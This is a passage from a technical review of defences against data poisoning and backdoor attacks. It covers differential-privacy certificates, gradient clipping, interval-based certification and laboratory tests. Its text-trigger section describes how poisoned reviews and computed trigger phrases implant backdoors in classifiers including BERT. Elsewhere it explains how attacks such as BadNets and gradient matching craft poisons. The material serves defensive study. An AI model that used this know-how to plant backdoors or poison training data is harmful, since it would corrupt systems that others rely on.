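If batches of about 128 images are drawn from a set of 60,000 that includes 80 poisons, the chance that a batch contains at least one poison is about 16%. Liu and colleagues treated the poisons as a single record that enters batches with this probability, which is higher than the probability for any one poison. They then added up the privacy loss from all the training steps using Rényi differential privacy, a more detailed measure that works much like the moments accountant.

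They reported large gains in certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate for at least r changes. On Fashion-MNIST with a noise multiplier of 3, their method had 52.21% certified accuracy at 80 changes. The other methods they tried, including the bound from Ma and colleagues, reached at most 27.23%.

However, the proof contains an error, which Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) identified in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. If three poisons land in the same batch, their capped gradients can shift the sum by 3C, but the proof allows for a shift of only C however many poisons are present. With 80 poisons and the batches described above, only about 1.3% of batches contain more than one poison. A valid proof must still account for those batches, where the poisons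 can have the most effect.

The corrected theorem keeps the probability 1 − (1 − q)^r but divides the noise multiplier by r. For 80 poisons, this reduces the multiplier from 3 to 0.0375. This version is valid but very pessimistic, because it treats every batch with any poison as if it contained all 80. The true guarantee lies between the two versions. Until someone recalculates the certificates, the 52.21% figure and the advantage over the other methods are unproven.

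### Certificates from privacy profiles

Saxena and colleagues avoid both the error and the pessimism by accounting for how many poisons each batch might contain. If each of r poisons enters a batch with probability q, the number present follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in r tosses of a biased coin. With j poisons present, the gradient sum can shift by up to jC. The analysis gives each possible shift its correct probability, then combines the training steps numerically. The attacker may add some records and remove others, so the method checks every split between additions and removals, which means 81 cases for 80 changes.

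They also stop summarising training by a single ε and δ. Any DP-SGD run satisfies many pairs at once, with a smaller ε going with a larger δ. The privacy profile, written δ(ε), gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. After the attack, the leading class has a probability of at least

the maximum over ε of e^(−ε) × (p₁ − δ(ε))

where δ(ε) is now the profile for the whole group of changes. A similar formula limits the runner-up from above, and the certificate holds if the leader's lower limit exceeds the runner-up's upper limit. For each prediction, the method can pick whichever values of ε work best. Given only the cap, the noise and the random selection of batches, no other method can prove more. A better certificate would have to use facts about the data or the network.

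They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and certified higher accuracies than the analysis by Liu and colleagues did. They present the accuracies only as curves, but their settings allow a rough estimate of how many poisoned records a certificate can cover. They used a noise multiplier of 3, batches of about 128 and, in the main tests, eight passes over the data. They note that at such settings a training step behaves almost as if it used every record and added noise with a standard deviation of σ/q times the cap, which is about 1,400 times the cap for MNIST.

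Eight passes take 3,750 steps, so each added poisoned example contributes a total shift of about √3,750/1,400, or 0.044 standard deviations. A vote split 90% to 5% keeps the same winner under a shift of up to about 1.46 standard deviations, which allows just over 30 added poisoned examples. Summarising the same training run as a single (ε, δ) pair, with δ = 0.00001, gives an ε of roughly 0.14, and general group privacy then certifies only ten. The models and votes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the analysis.

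Saxena and colleagues observed that longer training weakens the certificates, and the estimate explains why. The shift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long halves the number of poisons a given vote can withstand. Longer training may improve the votes, which would partly offset this.

These results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet. The certificates cover only the MNIST or CIFAR-10 images used in private training, so they offer no guarantee against an attacker who poisoned ImageNet.

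### Triggers at test time

Backdoor attacks change the input to the finished model as well as the training data. If the voting models receive an image with a trigger patch, and the certificate covers all the poisoned examples in the training data, then models trained on clean data would have picked the same winner for that image. The poisoning has therefore not changed the result, but the patch could still cause a mistake by hiding an important part of the picture.

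Saxena and colleagues add noise to the test image as well as to the training steps. Their certificate covers poisoned training data and a changed test image at the same time, but only if the change to the image is small. In one set of tests on MNIST, the length of that change could be at most 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning four black pixels white is a change of length 2. The certificate therefore suits faint triggers better than a visible patch like the one in BadNets.

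### Comparison with ensembles

Certificates do not require differential privacy. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains an ordinary model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. An added poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 90 of 100 models predict one class and 5 predict the runner-up, the lead is 85 votes, and each poisoned example can reduce it by at most two. The prediction therefore withstands 42 added poisoned examples, compared with just over 30 for private training in the estimate above.

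This certificate requires no cap and no noise. It is also deterministic, as *Run-Off Election* (2023), which improves the vote, points out, so it has no chance of being wrong because of sampling error. But each model learns from very little data. With 100 parts, a model sees only 600 of the 60,000 MNIST digits, so it may vote less reliably. Using more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which is about half the number of parts, but leaves each model with even fewer examples. In private training, every model can learn from the whole dataset, but the noise obscures part of what it could learn.

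Saxena and colleagues compared their certificates with ensembles of models trained on separate parts of the data, using 100 parts for CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 and 200 for MNIST. The better choice depends on whether small training sets or noisy training steps harm the votes more. Separate parts work better for an easy task that a model can learn from a few hundred examples. For a harder task, private training has an advantage only if the models stay accurate despite the noise, which is difficult under strong privacy.

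Randomness can also be added to the data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a random sample of the training set and add noise to the images. In a task that uses only the digits 1 and 7, they certified over 45% accuracy against small changes to 2% of the training images and to the test image. An earlier method that used noise without sampling certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the training images were changed. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the MNIST tasks, and their guarantee does not depend on capped gradients.

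### More privacy is not always more protection

In the formula for certified predictions, a smaller ε covers more poisons if p₁ and p₂ stay the same. But a smaller ε usually requires more noise, which makes the models less accurate and brings p₁ and p₂ closer together. If noise lowers p₁ from 90% to 40% and raises p₂ from 5% to 30%, then ln(p₁/p₂) falls from 2.89 to 0.29, and ε must be ten times smaller to keep the same certificate.

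Xie and colleagues found this effect in federated learning, where their privacy guarantee covers all of one user's data and their certificate gives the number of malicious users tolerated, not the number of poisoned records. They could certify the most predictions with moderately strong privacy, and fewer with very strong privacy. But their lower bound on the loss that the attacker tries to minimise always rose as privacy got stronger.

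That difference shows the main limit of the theorem from Ma and colleagues, which is that both sides of J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(D) refer to a private model. J(D) is the attacker's cost when the defender trains a private model, rather than an ordinary one, on clean data. Suppose an ordinary model classifies an image correctly with probability 0.99 on clean data and 0.60 after poisoning. A private model might start at 0.70 because of its noise. With ε = 0.1 and ten poisons, the theorem guarantees only that this probability stays above about 0.26. The private model could do worse than the ordinary one both before and after the attack without contradicting the theorem.

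A procedure that ignores its training data and guesses at random has ε = 0, so no amount of poisoning can change how it behaves, but it is useless. Certified accuracy reflects this, because random guessing among ten equally common classes is right only 10% of the time. A high certified accuracy still does not prove that private training is safer than ordinary training, because an ordinary model may also be hard to poison even though it has no certificate of this type.

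The theorem also does not show that the cap protects against poisoning by itself. Because ε does not depend on C, two DP-SGD runs that differ only in C have the same guarantee relative to their own clean performance. If the trainer removes the noise and keeps the cap, no finite ε applies, and the bound becomes J(D′) ≥ 0. A capped model without noise may still resist poisoning, but showing that requires a different kind of proof or an experiment that trains capped and ordinary models on the same poisoned data.

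## What can be proved from the cap alone

Even without noise, the cap guarantees that k added poisoned examples can shift the parameters by at most ηkC/B in one step, where η is the learning rate, C is the cap and B is the batch size. A proof about the finished model has to extend this bound to all of training, and multiplying it by the number of steps is not enough.

### How small gaps grow

Suppose we train two copies of a model from the same starting point, and one copy has a single poisoned example in its first batch. The gap between their weights can then grow without any more poisoned examples, because the copies' gradients differ even on clean ones.

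Whether the gap between the copies grows depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose the copies differ in one parameter, and the clean gradient changes at a rate h as that parameter increases. Each step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If η is small, the copies move closer together in a valley of the loss, where h is positive, and move apart on a ridge, where h is negative. With η = 0.1 and h = −0.1, the factor is 1.01, so a gap of 0.001 grows to about 21 after 1,000 steps. Adding up the one-step bounds would have given only 0.001, because only one batch contained a poisoned example.

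A neural network's loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so both effects occur. The cap prevents endless exponential growth because it limits the clean gradients too. Neither copy can move further than ηC in one step, so the copies can separate by at most 2ηC per step, or 2ηCT after T steps. With η = 0.1, C = 1 and 10,000 steps, this limit is 2,000, whereas simple addition gives 10 for one added poison per batch. The limit is also the same for one replaced example as for a thousand, so it isn't useful for assessing small attacks.

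A tighter bound holds for simple models such as logistic regression with two classes. The loss is convex, so a sufficiently small step on clean examples never moves two copies of the model further apart. Capping preserves this property because, for such a model, it has the same effect as switching to another convex loss. The gaps from separate steps therefore add up without being amplified, and the total shift after T steps is at most T times the one-step bound.

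### Following every model an attacker could produce

For neural networks, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, proposed a way to calculate the possible damage during training. They called the method Abstract Gradient Training, and Sosnin and colleagues extended it in 2025. The software trains the model as usual, but also keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every parameter. Any model that an allowed attack could produce must lie within these intervals. The procedure is as follows:

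1. Start each interval at the parameter's initial value, with no width.
2. In the forward pass, which computes the model's answers, find the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have, given the intervals.
3. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, find the range of every entry of every example's gradient.
4. Combine these ranges into a range for the batch's average gradient, allowing for the worst poisons.
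5. Subtract η times the highest average gradient from each parameter's lowest value, and η times the lowest average gradient from its highest value.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every batch.

At the end, the defender uses the intervals to check the property of interest. For a single prediction, the software calculates the range of each class's score over all models in the intervals. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed poisoning can change the prediction. To cover a backdoor trigger, the calculation must also include every trigger the attacker might add to the input.

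The certificate applies to one ordinary model, so the defender does not need to train hundreds of models and take a vote. Sampling error also cannot make it wrong. But the intervals usually contain many models that no attack could produce, so a missing certificate does not mean a successful attack exists.

The proof assumes that the attacker may know, but cannot change, the order of the data, the initial parameters and settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Adding an example to a dataset would normally reshuffle the batches and break the assumption of a fixed order, so the proof suits replaced examples better than added ones. Sosnin and colleagues note that they could relax these assumptions, but this would take more computation and weaken the guarantees.

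### Why arbitrary poisons require a cap

The method works without a cap if the attacker can make only limited changes, such as flipping labels or altering each pixel slightly, because a poisoned example's gradient then has a finite range. An attacker who can replace whole examples can make the gradient arbitrarily large. For example, if a model predicts θx and trains on half the squared error, the gradient is x(θx − y), and the attacker can make it as large as they like in either direction by choosing the label y. After one step, the interval for θ runs from minus infinity to plus infinity.

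Truncating each entry at κ prevents this, and Theorem 8 of the 2025 paper gives the resulting range of the average. For each parameter separately, the sum is highest when n poisons with entries of κ replace the n examples with the smallest entries, and lowest when n poisons with entries of −κ replace the n examples with the largest.

Suppose a batch has five examples whose entries for one parameter are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, with an average of 0.12. If κ = 1 and the attacker can replace one example, the highest possible sum is 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8, and the lowest is −0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.8. The average therefore lies between −0.16 and 0.36. After the first step, the parameters are no longer known exactly, so each clean entry becomes a range. The theorem uses the upper ends of these ranges for the highest sum and the lower ends for the lowest.

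This cap limits each entry of the gradient, not its length. In a network with 70,000 parameters, κ = 0.05 still permits a gradient of length 13. Similar reasoning could extend to DP-SGD's form of clipping, since a length cap of C also keeps each entry between −C and C. The resulting bound would be loose, however, because it would allow a poison to push every parameter by C at once, which the length cap forbids.

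The calculation assumes the attacker can replace n examples in every batch, because this is easier to compute. The certificate still covers only n replacements in the whole dataset, since all of them might land in the same batch. With 100 batches, the intervals allow for 100n replacements in each pass through the data, 100 times as many as the certificate covers. If the poisons were sure to be spread at random, a defender could estimate how many each batch is likely to contain and obtain a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability.

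### Tests with arbitrary poisons

Only a few experiments in the two papers allow arbitrary poisons. The simplest uses 3,000 points that form two interlocking crescents. Sosnin and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on them for ten steps, using all the points in each step and κ = 0.5. They could certify predictions far from the boundary between the classes but not those close to it. The uncertified area was larger for arbitrary replacements than for attacks that only removed points, changed their features or flipped their labels.

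They also used the certificates for private prediction, in which the defender adds noise to a model's answers instead of to its training. An answer that stays the same after many arbitrary replacements reveals little about any one record, so it needs little noise. They tested this on artificial clusters of points, retinal scans and film reviews, with κ set to 0.06, 0.9 and 0.02. Accuracy stayed close to that of a noise-free model at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needs. They do not report how many replacements typical answers withstood, but their noise formula gives a rough indication. At ε = 1, it requires less noise than the standard method only when an answer withstands about 11 or more replacements.

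Sosnin and colleagues' 2024 paper compares the intervals with actual attacks on a network trained on household electricity use with κ = 0.05. In some runs, the attacker tried to stop the network from learning one target example by replacing some examples in each batch with copies of the target that had random labels. In others, the attacker inserted correctly labelled copies to make the network learn the target unusually fast. The error on the target stayed within the calculated limits in every run, as the proof requires, and never reached them. The attacks were simple and random, so they do not show how much closer to the limits a better attacker could push the error.

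Sosnin and colleagues also tested the choice of κ on retinal scans. They took a model that had learned to separate normal scans from two kinds of disease and trained its final layers on a third disease, with up to 600 poisons in batches of 6,000. Both papers report that increasing κ improved certified accuracy but reduced ordinary accuracy. Theorem 8 suggests the opposite, because a larger κ lets each poison change the update more and distorts the clean gradients less. The reported result would make sense if it described stronger clipping, which means a lower κ.

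The papers' clearest figures are for attackers with limited powers, and these figures are not evidence about the cap. On the retinal scans, an attacker who could only change labels had to mislabel about 600 scans per batch before the certified accuracy fell to that of the model before the extra training. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, the method took seconds, while Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees at every number of flips.

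### How fast the intervals widen

The method's main weakness is that it treats dependent quantities as independent. Take the model that predicts θx again, with one clean example where x = 2 and y = 2, so that the gradient is 4θ − 4. If θ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the gradient lies between −0.4 and 0.4. With η = 0.1, the method gives a new interval from 0.86 to 1.14. But the gradient is −0.4 when θ is 0.9 and 0.4 when θ is 1.1, so a model at 0.9 actually moves to 0.94, and one at 1.1 moves to 1.06. The real models get closer together while the interval gets 40% wider. After ten such steps without truncation, the interval would be 5.8 wide, and the real gap would be about 0.001.

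Sosnin and colleagues measured this looseness on a model with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps on 128 points. The attacker could flip one label, so the run needed no cap. The parameters' intervals had a total width of 339.7 and took two seconds to compute. An exact calculation, which treated all of training as one optimisation problem, gave a total width of 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Such calculations quickly become impractical as networks grow.

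Truncation slows the widening but does not stop it. Each interval can widen by at most 2ηκ per step. With the learning rate listed for the electricity data, η = 0.02, and κ = 0.05, that is 0.002 per step. One pass through the data takes roughly 205 steps, so an interval could widen by up to about 0.4. Over 10,000 steps it could widen by up to 20, which is far too wide to certify anything about an ordinary network.

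This is why the experiments are so small. The film-review classifier had one hidden layer of 100 neurons on top of fixed features from the language model GPT-2, with about 77,000 trained parameters in all. It trained for only three steps, each using all 40,000 reviews. Useful guarantees often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal training, and the intervals tend to widen exponentially with a network's depth. Tasks with many classes are also harder to certify than those with two. Running time is a smaller problem. The method usually takes about twice as long as ordinary training, although each step took almost ten times as long on the retinal scans.

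### Large gradients from clean data

Optimisation theory deals with an easier problem, in which nobody has tampered with the data but a few examples have enormous gradients. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) allow gradients with infinite variance and assume only that the average of ||g||^a is at most M^a, for some a above 1 and no greater than 2. Smaller values of a allow more extreme gradients.

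They cap the k-th example in each batch at M × k^(1/a), so later examples get higher caps. With a suitably small constant learning rate, the average squared length of the true gradient over T steps is then, in expectation, at most

2Δ/(ηT) + 8M²/B^(2(a−1)/a)

where Δ is the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The first term shrinks with longer training and the second with larger batches. With 1,000 examples per batch, the second term is 0.008M² for a = 2 and 0.08M² for a = 1.5. A similar bound holds with high probability for a single training run. A short gradient means that training has nearly levelled off, though not necessarily at a good model.

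In practice, Nobile and Grohs found that a constant cap may work better. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on small photographs in 100 classes. Test accuracy was 64.64% with per-example clipping, 58.84% with whole-batch clipping and 57.96% with neither. They suggest that a few outliers with very large gradients had been hindering training. So a cap does not always reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Training was about 1.3 times slower with per-example clipping than with whole-batch clipping, and for GPT-2 the extra time outweighed the benefit.

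For GPT-2, they instead divided each batch into 64 groups of eight text sequences and capped each group's gradient. This slightly improved the final loss with almost no overhead. As a defence, it would be weaker than per-example clipping, because a poisoned example with a huge gradient could dominate its group's gradient and so control 1/64 of the capped total instead of 1/512.

### Wrong labels

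Capping is less successful against wrong labels, even random ones. In *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) found that clipping alone does not make a model robust to label noise, though they had expected it to help because it limits trust in any single example. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains why this happens in linear models, where clipping the gradient amounts to changing the loss in a way that still lets outliers influence training.

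In logistic regression with two classes and inputs of length 1, an example's gradient has length 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. A mislabelled example with p = 0.001 has a gradient of length 0.999, while a correctly labelled borderline example with p = 0.5 has one of length 0.5. A cap of 0.5 or lower makes the two lengths equal, but no cap can make the mislabelled example's gradient shorter than the correctly labelled one's.

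Menon and colleagues proposed capping a different quantity, the rate at which the loss changes with p. For the usual loss, −log p, this rate has size 1/p. The gradient's length is 1/p times p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes with the model's score. Capping 1/p at 2 reduces the mislabelled example's gradient to 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002, and leaves the borderline example's at 0.5. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Marlen Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, set out to replicate the claim that some label noise defeats losses of the ordinary clipped type but not the modified ones.

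The modified loss also gives almost no weight to correct examples that the model confidently gets wrong, such as rare cases. An attacker could get around it by placing poisons in the data from the start of training, when the model is not yet confident about anything. With p = 0.3, for example, a poison's gradient would still have length 0.42, compared with 0.7 under the usual loss.

### Random errors and deliberate ones

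The theorem from Nobile and Grohs assumes that every example is drawn independently from one distribution, and that the trainer wants a low average loss on that distribution. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the gradients satisfy the assumption about M, the theorem still applies, but the average loss now includes the poisoned examples. The theorem then guarantees progress on a loss that the model can lower partly by doing what the attacker wants.

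Larger batches also average out random outliers but not aligned poisons, and the theorem's rising caps let such poisons shift the average further. With a = 1.5 and 1,000 examples per batch, the caps average about 60M. Ten poisons at their caps could shift the batch's average gradient by 0.6M, while the true average gradient has length at most M. With 8,000 examples and the same 1% of poisons, the shift could reach 2.4M. Poisons that large would violate the theorem's assumption about M, so the theorem gives no protection against them.

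*Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023) allows for corrupted examples. It sets the cap at a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths, such as the median, so the cap falls as the gradients shrink. For general losses, it proves only that training reaches a region where the true gradient is about as large as the error in estimating it. In experiments with constant caps, a higher cap sometimes led to poor convergence even when few examples were corrupted, and choosing a good value required prior knowledge of the data.

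## Laboratory tests of private training against known poisoning attacks

Certificates cover every attack within their limits, but for ordinary neural networks those limits are still narrow. A more direct test is to poison a training set, train one model with the defence and one without it, and compare them. Passing this test shows only that the defence stops the attacks the researchers tried, with the number of poisoned examples they used.

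Hong and colleagues ran one of the first broad tests of DP-SGD against poisoning. They wanted a defence that did not depend on the type of attack. Earlier defences mostly searched for suspicious examples and removed them, and so relied on assumptions about what poisoned examples look like. Since every attack has to work through gradients, they began by comparing the gradients of poisoned and clean examples.

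### Longer gradients that point elsewhere

In the first comparison, a logistic regression model was trained on 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats from Fashion-MNIST, plus 100 poisons made by laying pictures of coats over pictures of dresses and keeping the label "dress". The poisons had longer gradients than the clean pictures, and the two groups' gradients pointed in broadly opposite directions. The gap in length was wider when a small neural network that had already learned the clean pictures was retrained, because by then the clean gradients were short.

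Another experiment built a backdoor by adding a white square to the corner of some pictures, labelling them "coat", and retraining the network with these poisons making up 1% of the data. At first the poisons again had much longer gradients than the clean pictures. The difference had faded by the end of 20 passes through the data, because the network had learned to associate the square with coats without unlearning anything about clean pictures. A cap therefore shortens the poisons' gradients most early in the attack, although it may prolong that phase by slowing the learning of the backdoor.

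These measurements do not show how much longer each poison's gradient was. Hong and colleagues averaged the gradients of each group over a pass through the data and compared the two averages. Clean gradients partly cancel when averaged, while the gradients of similar poisons reinforce each other. Even if every gradient had length 1 and a cap had nothing to shorten, the clean average could have length 0.05 and the poison average nearly 1, a ratio of almost 20.

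### Gradient shaping

Hong and colleagues concluded that a general defence should limit the length of gradients and reduce the differences in their direction before each model update, an approach they called gradient shaping. DP-SGD was a convenient way to test it because the cap limits length and they expected the noise to disrupt the poisons' common direction.

They were not trying to protect privacy and did not calculate ε. Several of their most useful settings had no noise, or a noise multiplier of 0.01, which gives almost no privacy. They acknowledge that DP-SGD helped even in configurations with no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the theorems that derive resistance to poisoning from privacy cannot explain those results.

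The tests used logistic regression, a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network, a type suited to images. The data came from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase-100, a collection of shopping records in 100 classes. The training set for Purchase-100 had 10,000 records. The tests used caps of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.1, first without noise and then with it. The measure of damage was the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the clean, undefended model's accuracy. A fall from 80% to 72%, for example, is a drop of 0.1.

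### Flipped labels and 3,970 copies of a coat

Two indiscriminate attacks were tested on the logistic regression model that distinguishes dresses from coats. The simpler one added pictures with flipped labels. With 40 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones, the relative accuracy drop was 0.028 without a cap and 0.011 with a cap of C = 4. Caps of 1 and 0.1 did no better, and adding noise made the result worse. The cap removed more than half of the damage, but the damage was small, so a model with an accuracy of about 80% gained less than one and a half percentage points.

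The second attack, which Steinhardt and two co-authors published in 2017, calculates poisons that do as much harm as possible. At the same 40%, it caused a drop of 0.178. Caps between 4 and 8 did not reduce the drop, and a cap of 2 increased it to 0.217. Noise did not help either.

Hong and colleagues found the reason when they examined the 4,320 poisons. Of these, 3,970 were copies of a single coat picture, and the other 350 were copies of two dress pictures. An average batch of 300 contained about 79 copies of the coat picture. Copies have identical gradients, so even after capping they add up to 79 times the gradient of one copy. The model learned the poisons first and gave over 90% of them the attacker's labels, while its accuracy on clean training pictures stayed below 80%. In the label-flipping attack, it learned under 30% of the poisons, because they were scattered among similar pictures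 with correct labels.

The increase at C = 2 may have a related cause. Once the model has fitted the poisons, the clean pictures it gets wrong have long gradients, and a tight cap weakens those corrections. Hong and colleagues describe the poisons as unrealistic, and a simple search for duplicates would find them. An attacker could try to avoid that search by varying each copy slightly, which would leave the gradients nearly identical.

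### One poison or several

The targeted tests used Shafahi and colleagues' method and assumed an attacker who knew the model's parameters. Hong and colleagues first trained each model on clean data, then retrained it for 50 passes with a poison added. The test was demanding for the defender because an attack counted as successful if any of up to 100 candidate poisons, each used alone, changed the model's answer on the target at any point during retraining.

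The cap alone worked well against single poisons on the simpler tasks. For logistic regression on Purchase-100, a cap of 0.1 cut the attack success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, with a relative accuracy drop below 0.1. For the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a cap of 1 cut the success rate to 1.33%, with a relative accuracy drop of 0.04. These rates come from small samples. For example, 46.58% is 34 of 73 targets.

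On CIFAR-10, a gradient cap of 0.1 reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 21%, but the convolutional network lost almost half of its accuracy, a drop of 0.48. Private training with a noise multiplier of 0.4 gave about the same success rate, 21.21%, with an accuracy drop of only 0.15. Noise alone rarely improves accuracy, so the smaller drop presumably came from combining it with a looser cap. On Purchase-100, a cap of 4 with a noise multiplier of 0.01 did about as well as a cap of 0.1 alone. The best result was on Fashion-MNIST, where no attacks succeeded with a cap of 2 and a noise multiplier of 0.8.

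The cap was much less effective against several poisons at once. On Purchase-100, the attacker succeeded at least 94.67% of the time at every cap. Lowering the cap from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43 and reduced accuracy by only 0.011. That is a real obstacle for an attacker who can add only two or three records, but making the cap 80 times tighter only multiplied the number of poisons needed by five. Even lower caps brought no further benefit, as one would expect once the cap shortens nearly all the clean and poisoned gradients.

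Strong noise stopped most of these attacks, but it also made the models much less accurate. With a cap of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, attacks on the logistic regression model succeeded 7.14% of the time and needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the model's accuracy dropped by 0.748. In the neural network, a noise multiplier of 1 prevented every attack, but accuracy dropped by 0.612. These failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness, because models this inaccurate may have learned too little from any of their data, including the poisons.

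Hong and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to noise that stays the same size while the gradients shrink during training. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass. This would give up the privacy guarantee, but a defender concerned only with preventing poisoning does not need it.

### Protecting a model before or during retraining

Many developers start from an existing model and retrain it on their own data, so they may control only one of the two stages. Hong and colleagues tested this case with logistic regression on Purchase-100. When both stages used ordinary training, single poisons succeeded against 46.58% of targets. When only the retraining stage used private training, with a cap of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01, the success rate fell to 17.81%.

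Private training in the first stage alone worked about as well. A single poison succeeded against 16.67% of targets, even though the retraining used neither a cap nor noise. With several poisons, the attacker still succeeded every time but needed 3.47 on average, compared with 1.79 when both stages were ordinary. When only the retraining was private, the success rate of attacks with several poisons fell to 61.64%, with an average of 2.47 poisons.

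A company that publishes a model for others to retrain could therefore give them some protection. To find out where this protection comes from, Hong and colleagues trained two small networks on 700 artificial points and found that the one trained privately was more confident about points near the boundary between the classes. An attacker would then have to change the parameters more to move a target across that boundary. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a toy problem, and the retraining results come from one type of model on one dataset.

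### Trigger phrases in text

In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied gradient shaping to models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, questions by the type of answer they call for, and Wikipedia descriptions by topic. The models ranged from a simple one that represents a text as a collection of separate words to BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters.

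The attacker put the phrase "differential privacy" in front of 100 film reviews, 25 questions or 500 Wikipedia descriptions and gave them the wrong label. In each case, the altered texts made up less than 0.5% of the training data. Xu and colleagues measured success as the share of texts the model misclassified as the attacker wanted when the phrase was present, minus the share it misclassified that way when the phrase was absent. A failed attack can therefore score slightly below zero.

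In six of the nine combinations of model and task, some cap or level of noise kept the attack's success below 5% while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. For BERT on film reviews, a cap of 0.00001 without noise reduced success from 90.7% to −0.9% and accuracy from 88.2% to 84.8%. A cap this low probably shortens almost every gradient to the same length, which gives each text equal influence on the model.

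The questions were much harder to protect. With a cap of 0.000001, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.8%, but the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. A cap one-tenth that size reduced the attack's success rate to 16%, but it also reduced accuracy to 62%. Xu and colleagues point out that the questions average only 11 words, so a two-word trigger makes up a large part of the text.

They also tested triggers that an attacker calculates from a trained model's gradients. For the convolutional network on Wikipedia descriptions, the calculated trigger was ".638, rijksmonument, backlots". The results with the cap alone were as follows:

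| Cap | Success, fixed phrase | Accuracy | Success, calculated trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| 0.0001 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.00001 | 0.2% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 97.8% | 76.8% | 98.3% |
| 0.0000001 | −0.3% | 96.7% | −0.1% | 96.8% |

The paper's main text says a cap of 0.0001 almost eliminated the effect of the fixed phrase, but its detailed results show that this took a cap of 0.00001. The effect drops abruptly between the two caps while accuracy stays practically the same, so a defender could not detect the change from accuracy. Testing a cap against one trigger also cannot show whether it is low enough for another. A defender who chose 0.00001 after testing the fixed phrase would have been almost completely exposed to the calculated trigger, which required a cap 100 times lower.

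Xu and colleagues argue that the cap and the noise work better together. For BERT on film reviews, the attack's success rate was 50.1% with a cap of 0.0001, 90.8% with a noise multiplier of 0.005, and 33.9% with both. But a cap of 0.00001 alone stopped the attack, though it lowered accuracy by two more percentage points. On Wikipedia descriptions, the attack on BERT still had a 44.5% success rate with the combination they chose, while the tighter cap alone eliminated it at the same accuracy of 99.2%. The results on the questions support their view better, because the combination reduced the success rate to 30.8% at 87.4% accuracy, and neither the cap nor the noise came close to that alone.

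Training also took longer. With a cap of 0.000001, the models needed an average of 28.7 passes through the data instead of 8.9.

### Patches on photographs

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested DP-SGD on images again because earlier studies disagreed about it. They used ResNet-50, a much larger network than those of Hong and colleagues. It had already been trained on ImageNet, and they trained only its final layers on CIFAR-10. Following the BadNets attack, they added a four-by-four-pixel patch to pictures from one class. When they poisoned half of that class (2,500 pictures), the backdoor worked 98.1% of the time on an undefended model.

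With only 10% of the class poisoned, DP-SGD with ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate at or below 1%. Accuracy was 88.67%, compared with 91.24% for the ordinary model. The group privacy theorem gives no guarantee against 500 poisoned pictures at ε = 2, so the defence did far better than the theorem requires. But at ε = 1, the attack succeeded more often as the share of poisoned pictures rose, while accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

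The training settings mattered as much as ε. When Razmi and colleagues varied the cap with the noise multiplier fixed at 5.6, neither accuracy nor attack success rose or fell steadily. With a low learning rate, a low cap could leave the backdoor in place. They suspect that such a model learns too slowly to recognise ordinary pictures but still picks up the patch, which is striking and always looks the same. They attribute the disagreement between earlier studies to differences in the cap, the noise and the training method.

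They also tested a method that trains 200 models on separate parts of the data and uses their votes to label examples for a final model. Against the heavier attack, it gave the best results of any method when it discarded examples on which the models disagreed and added no noise. That version offers no differential privacy, so the protection came from splitting the data and requiring agreement.

### Benchmarks that capped the whole batch

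Several other groups included DP-SGD when comparing defences for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. Many of their tests used gradient matching, also known as Witches' Brew. The attacker slightly alters the pixels of correctly labelled pictures, usually 500 of the 50,000 in the training set, so that their gradients point in the direction that would teach the model the wrong answer on a chosen target.

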